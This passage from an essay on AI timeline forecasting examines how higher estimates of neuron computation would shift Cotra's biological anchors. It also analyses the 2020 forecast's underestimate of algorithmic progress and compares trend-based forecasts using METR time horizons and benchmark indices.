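A 100-fold increase in running compute raises training compute by a factor of about 4,000, and a millionfold increase raises it by about 6e10. Cotra's rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in running compute raises training compute a hundredfold, rounds this up. The rule would be exact if α were 1, which is closer to how developers have since trained language models. With α at 1, a millionfold increase would raise training compute by a factor of 1e12.

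The lower figure for evolution comes from applying the increase only to the illustrative mammal population in the evolutionary estimate. The higher figure comes from applying it to every animal, including worms, although the findings about pyramidal cells give little reason to do that.

### Whether complex neurons mean more parameters

The network anchors have the widest ranges in the table. At a factor of 1e6, the two assumptions about parameters give answers that differ by a factor of about 63,000.

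Simply putting a higher brain figure into Cotra's model gives the higher answer, because the model always infers parameters from FLOP. Her reason was that most networks perform a similar number of FLOP per parameter. But finding that dendrites are complicated does not change how many synapses the brain has. If the extra computation is the same in every cell of a given type, a machine could learn it once, or a programmer could write it in, and the number of parameters the machine has to learn would barely change.

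The networks that copied the simulated pyramidal cell allow a rough check. Branch-ELM has 8,104 parameters. Giving each of the brain's 1e11 neurons its own separate copy would take 8e14 parameters, less than three times the 3e14 in Cotra's model. The data requirement would rise by a factor of about 2.2. Since Branch-ELM puts the brain's rate at 2e18 FLOP/s, or 2,000 times the original figure, training compute would rise by a factor of

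2,000 × 2.2 = 4,400

If parameters instead grow in proportion to the rate, the increase is nearly 900,000. If all neurons of one type shared the same parameters, it would be close to 2,000.

Human learning gives another reason to doubt the higher figures. In the original short-horizon anchor, the model trains on 1e15 subjective seconds of experience, equal to a million human lifetimes. If the brain's compute rate is a million times higher and parameters grow to match, the model needs about 60 billion lifetimes, more than half the number of people who have ever lived. Yet each person would still learn what they know in one lifetime, however many FLOP/s it takes to imitate their neurons. The scaling rule describes artificial networks, so this doesn't refute it, but it is odd to infer from a discovery about neurons that learning takes more data.

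However, with 3e14 parameters and a millionfold increase in the rate, the model would perform about 3e7 FLOP per parameter per second, far outside the range that Cotra considered normal. Her objection to the genome anchor also applies here, since researchers might not know how to use so much arithmetic with so few parameters. A hundredfold increase is easier to believe. It implies about 3,000 FLOP per parameter per second, three times the top of her range, and developers have since found a practical way to use each parameter more often. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, running the same network again for each piece of text.

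The lower figures are therefore the better guide for a factor of 100 or 1,000. For a factor of 1e6, the better guide depends on how someone would build a machine that uses that much computation, and we can't learn that from studies of neurons.

### From orders of magnitude to years

A higher training requirement delays a forecast by the time it takes for the extra compute to become available. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows by a constant factor each year,

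delay in years = log₁₀(increase in training compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

At 3.6-fold growth a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten attributes to forecasts such as Cotra's, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years. At 10.7-fold growth a year, its figure for the period since 2020, a tenfold increase takes just under a year.

| Increase in training compute | Cases in which it occurs | Delay at 3.6x a year | Delay at 10.7x a year |
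|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Evolution, rate × 100, mammals only | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 100 | Lifetime, genome, and networks with fixed parameters, rate × 100 | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 3,000 | Evolution, rate × 1e6, mammals only | 6.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 4,000 | Networks with growing parameters, rate × 100 | 6.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1e6 | Lifetime, genome, and networks with fixed parameters, rate × 1e6 | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |
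| 6e10 | Networks with growing parameters, rate × 1e6 | 19.4 years | 10.5 years |

The Branch-ELM calculation, with separate parameters for every neuron, gives a delay of 6.5 years at the slower rate and 3.5 at the faster one. The evidence supports a smaller change if a machine doesn't have to reproduce individual spikes. In the earlier example, where dendrites multiplied the compute for firing decisions by ten, the brain's compute per second rose by a factor of only 5.5. With fixed parameters, that increase delays the network anchors by 1.3 years at the slower rate and 0.7 at the faster one.

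The growth rate of effective compute affects these delays as much as the neurons do. A millionfold increase with fixed parameters delays the forecast by 5.8 years at the faster rate, which is less than the delay from a 4,000-fold increase at the slower rate. People who agree about dendrites can therefore disagree about how much dendrites matter to a forecast if they expect effective compute to grow at different rates.

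### Where the calculation fails

Constant growth is the weakest assumption in the conversion to years. Cotra expected fast growth until 2025 and slower growth afterwards. In Epoch AI's summary of her later trends, spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years. Together these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so a tenfold increase takes around 2.6 years. A hundredfold increase takes about five years, and the largest increase in the table takes about 28.

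Even that may be too short, because she also set limits on each trend. Hardware prices level off after improving by six orders of magnitude, spending can't exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and algorithms can improve only so far. A requirement even slightly above those limits never becomes affordable in her model. A large enough increase in the neuron estimate could therefore move part of the forecast from mid-century to never.

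Effective compute could also grow faster as AI systems improve. In the models by Davidson and Epoch, this happens because AI systems automate some of the research that produces better AI. An extra order of magnitude then takes less time if it comes late, when AI is already doing much of that research.

The anchors also become inconsistent with each other when the increase is large. At a factor of 1e6 with growing parameters, the medium-horizon anchor requires 2e45 FLOP, while the evolution anchor requires 3e44 if the increase applies only to mammals. Someone who still gives a 90% chance that evolution's compute or less would be enough, as Cotra did, can't also give a 30% chance that the minimum needed is several times what evolution used. They would have to move some of that 30% to anchors that require less compute or give up their confidence in the evolutionary total.

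Cotra's forecast may already include some of the increase. She treated 1e16 FLOP per subjective second as an imprecise figure, and allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction when she compared the size of a transformative model with that of a brain. She also mentioned that "the human brain is much more powerful than we think" as one possible reason the requirement might exceed her long-horizon estimate. Evidence for a higher figure should shift probability toward the upper part of her range, but moving the whole range up by the full factor would count some of the same uncertainty twice.

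The table also keeps her rule that a transformative model runs at ten times the brain's rate. She chose that margin partly by judging how well the architectures of 2020 compared with natural ones, so it has to change if the figures for natural brains do. On her original figures, a mouse brain runs at about 1e12 FLOP/s, and Karnofsky describes GPT-3 as a bit smaller than a mouse brain. If a mouse's neurons took a million times as much compute, its brain would run at 1e18 FLOP/s. GPT-3 would then have no more computing power than about a hundred of the mouse's 1e8 neurons, which is fewer neurons than a roundworm has, yet it could write fluent English on almost any subject.

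One explanation is that copying a neuron takes far more compute than doing its share of the brain's work. Another is that artificial networks use their compute much better than brains do. In either case, a forecaster who raises the brain's rate by a factor of a million should not keep multiplying it by ten. That margin would have to fall well below one, which would cancel much of the increase.

If the margin stayed at ten and the higher rate were correct, running the model would be a problem as well as training it. A model that ran on 1e22 FLOP per subjective second would need a hundred million V100 chips to match the speed of one person. At the price Carlsmith quoted in 2020, those chips would cost a trillion dollars. Even after someone had paid to train the model, they could afford to run very few copies, so its effect on the economy would be delayed until hardware became cheaper or the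 design became more efficient.

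## Which forecasts need a brain figure, and which do without

How much a discovery about neurons should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

| What the forecaster wants to know | What they need | Do complex neurons matter? |
|---|---|---|
| When somebody could run a copy of a brain | Emulation cost, plus memory and a map of the brain | Yes, directly |
| How many AI workers a stock of chips could run | Running cost of the AI system, with the brain's as a stand-in until the system exists | Only if the work requires copying what neurons do |
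| How much training might be enough | A total in FLOP, for which lifetime and evolutionary compute are at best loose bounds | Only as far as they raise the compute needed for the brain's tasks |
| When a training run of a given size becomes affordable | Trends in chip prices and spending | No |
| When AI will be able to do a certain kind of work | Measured trends in what AI can do | No |

Forecasts of brain emulation most clearly need a brain figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacks nearly every other use of biology in AI forecasting, but he can imagine that uploading a particular person would require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in detail. He finds it far-fetched that general intelligence needs all of that detail.

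The number of AI workers follows from a short calculation:

number of workers = chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ FLOP/s per worker

Suppose a company owns a million chips that each deliver 1e15 FLOP/s. If a worker needs 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the company can run a million workers. If a worker needs 2e18 FLOP/s, the compute it takes to copy every neuron with Branch-ELM, it can run only 500.

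Forecasters have to choose between such figures only until somebody builds a suitable system, because after that they can use the amount of compute the system needs to run. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. At two FLOP per parameter, that is 9e11 FLOP per token. A copy producing 100 tokens a second would need 9e13 FLOP/s, so the million chips could run about 11 million copies if arithmetic were the only limit. This estimate doesn't cover how much useful work each copy does, but no discovery about dendrites would change the compute a copy needs.

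Training could need less than lifetime compute, since a machine might learn more efficiently than a child, and it could need more than evolutionary compute. Even if both were firm bounds, the range between them would span 17 orders of magnitude, from Cotra's total of 1e24 FLOP for a lifetime to 1e41 FLOP for evolution. Effective compute would take about 17 years to cross that range if it grew 10.7-fold a year, and about 31 years if it grew 3.6-fold.

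### Does the brain's compute constrain other designs?

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but they have no such graph for the other two. The brain provides a single data point, the amount of computation natural selection ended up using, and natural selection's methods were very different from ours.

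Yudkowsky's best-known illustration uses energy. The brain draws 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw that much. We can easily see that this comparison is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing computation seems more reasonable only because we don't know how the brain uses its computation or how the first human-level AI will use its own.

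He also expects estimates based on biology to be too high. The computation required should fall as knowledge accumulates, and he is confident that people who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind that needs fewer operations per second than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous amount of work in parallel. A chip can carry out a billion steps in sequence, and it can simulate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn. But a parallel machine often can't speed up a task whose steps depend on each other. Similarly, precise hardware can simulate noisy hardware far more easily than the reverse.

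These are good reasons to think that a computer could do the brain's work with less computation than copying its neurons would take. But a forecaster can't work out from them how much less, or when somebody will achieve it, and Yudkowsky deliberately avoids naming years.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the comparison in a reply to the argument about watts, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, if systems had begun to match insects at about an insect's power consumption, and if nobody had a better measure. He thinks computation meets conditions like these. Such a correlation makes the brain's figure worth considering, but it doesn't show that the first human-level AI will need a similar amount of computation.

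In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts many criticisms of Cotra's forecast. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error her calculations assume, and that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle. Her forecast leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, unlike climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. He therefore uses the forecast to judge which dates would be surprising.

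Under her projections, somebody could afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing by 2060, and researchers would have had 40 years to improve their methods. Karnofsky would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, but he gives it a probability of only 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. He gives at least 10% by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100.

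This works as a rough upper bound because, by the time an expensive method becomes affordable, somebody will probably have used it or found a better one. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes the expensive method would work. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Developers have since taken descendants of that design much further, which favours Karnofsky. But they also added new kinds of training, so their progress doesn't show that enlarging the model would have been enough.

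If the anchors are useful only as upper bounds, complex neurons give little support to the argument that AI must be far away. A higher estimate of the brain's compute means a brain-sized training run becomes affordable later, so it would be less surprising to reach 2060 without transformative AI. But transformative AI could still arrive earlier through a method that needs less compute.

### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

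Cotra's forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s. In February 2026, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s and looked for the mistake in Cotra's forecast. He relied on a review by John Crox, who had checked the growth rates in Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years.

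| Growth per year | Assumed by the forecasts | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | About 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8 is the assumed growth in effective compute divided by the assumed growth in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error.

The effect compounds, so after five years at these rates effective compute is about 230 times the level in the forecasts, and after ten years more than 50,000 times. Raising the brain's FLOP/s by a factor of 100 would raise the network anchors by a factor of 100 to 4,000, so using the wrong growth rate for ten years matters more than a 100-fold error in the brain figure.

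Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three years, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that no model can yet do. Even the 16-month rate is only about 1.7-fold a year, well short of 3.0. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, and hard ones.

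Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs shows that the measured gain from better software can depend heavily on the task. Modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used. The gain looks far larger at the 2015 standard, which the old software could not have reached with any practical amount of compute.

The benefit of an algorithmic improvement can also depend on the scale of training. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, one improvement saves 10% of the compute in a 1e20 FLOP run but 75% in a 1e25 FLOP run. A forecaster who measures progress on small models can therefore miss much of the improvement's effect on large ones. For the same reason, the 3.0 in the table may not apply at every scale.

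Davidson's version of the forecast had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by assuming that AI would speed up AI research. Crox used Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. Together these changes brought the forecast forward by 23 years without any new evidence about the brain. The new date agrees with many current forecasts, but this isn't strong evidence for the method, because nobody yet knows whether those forecasts are right.

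In a rejoinder on LessWrong, one writer argues that Alexander is too kind to the method. The writer says that much of the recent progress came from letting models reason at length before they answer, which Cotra's model did not include. The writer estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The writer sees this as the kind of change that Yudkowsky had warned would upset a forecast based on scaling.

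Alexander had considered the change but thought it too small to be a main cause of the error. A commenter on the rejoinder adds that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't rely on it indefinitely instead of more training.

The rejoinder also criticises combining rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one guess is wrong by many orders of magnitude, so is the product. Alexander had defended Cotra's average partly by arguing that its highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The rejoinder compares this to an economist's forecast that includes a 10% chance that Christ returns and ends all work and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister reading the forecast would still have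 reason to doubt the rest of it.

This is a fair criticism of the evolutionary anchor, but it doesn't show that the brain figure caused the error. Crox kept the model's brain-based training requirement and moved the date by 13 years by changing the growth rates.

Training runs remain far below most of the anchors. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 1e26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. A few runs may have been larger, and Nesov thinks Fable 5.0, one of the biggest models, may have taken about 3e26 FLOP. A run of 1e26 FLOP is a hundred times the compute of a human lifetime on Cotra's estimate, but her anchors assume 2020 algorithms. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7e28 FLOP with 2020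 algorithms. This exceeds the lifetime anchor even after she raised its median to 1e28. The short-horizon anchor is still about 140 times larger, the medium-horizon anchor 400,000 times larger and the evolution anchor a trillion times larger. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities.

### Forecasting from what AI can already do

Many forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 start from measurements of AI systems. The forecaster chooses something to measure, fits a trend to past results, decides what level would count as a milestone, and calculates when the trend will reach it.

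A common choice is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate,

time until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(milestone ÷ current horizon)

Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI systems were close to handling tasks that take a person a day. He reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself once this task length, called the horizon, reached between a few weeks and a few months. If a day is 8 hours of work, three weeks are 120 and three months are 520, the horizon has to double 3.9 times to grow from a day to three weeks and 6.0 times to reach three months. That takes 16 to 24 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or four to six months if it doubles every month.

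The result therefore depends heavily on the doubling time. After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in 2026, one commentator took 87 hours as the current horizon and assumed it would double every month. After seven months, the horizon would be about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If it doubled every four months instead, it would be about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work.

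The commentator also put the monthly doubling into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. With the other settings unchanged, the model predicted that an AI able to automate all of AI research would arrive by January 2027. Such calculations don't need an estimate of the brain's compute, but they may still be unreliable. The current horizon is also becoming more difficult to measure, because testing month-long tasks requires people who can spend a month on each. METR describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

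Forecasters can also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one scale. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best score began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, mostly because of OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which many people attributed to AI helping with AI research. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited later from the same advance in training. If so, the second acceleration could be a one-off improvement, and forecasters should not extrapolate it into an ever faster trend.

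Epoch AI compared 421 people's survey forecasts of these measurements for the end of 2025 with what happened, which gives some idea of how well people predict them.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
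| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on several benchmarks but predicted only about half the actual revenue. Cotra finished third. Predicting a test score a year ahead is much easier than predicting transformative AI decades ahead, so these results don't show that trends are reliable over longer periods. But forecasters can soon check and correct one-year predictions, whereas Cotra's original question could take decades to settle.

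Forecasts based on benchmark trends still need to connect scores to useful work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, had a median date of around 2031 for human-level AI, while Ege Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress reveals about progress toward human-level AI. Someone who forecasts from trends may have to guess what score or time horizon would be enough, just as Cotra had to guess how much compute would be enough.

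The AI Futures Project has checked the predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* in this way. *AI 2027* described AI systems automating all coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, the group found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the group changed this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It said that most of its uncertainty came from not knowing how capable a given amount of compute would make AI systems. Forecasters once used the brain to estimate this, but the group can now track the capabilities directly.

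Some forecasts still use a brain figure. A higher estimate of the compute needed for the brain's tasks would still delay the dates in Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, which inherited Cotra's method. According to the LessWrong rejoinder, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, praised Cotra's model but replaced the biological part with his own estimate of the compute required. Time horizons still compare AI with people, but they measure how long people take to do tasks such as fixing a bug. That time is the same whether imitating each neuron takes 1e4 FLOP/s or 2e10.
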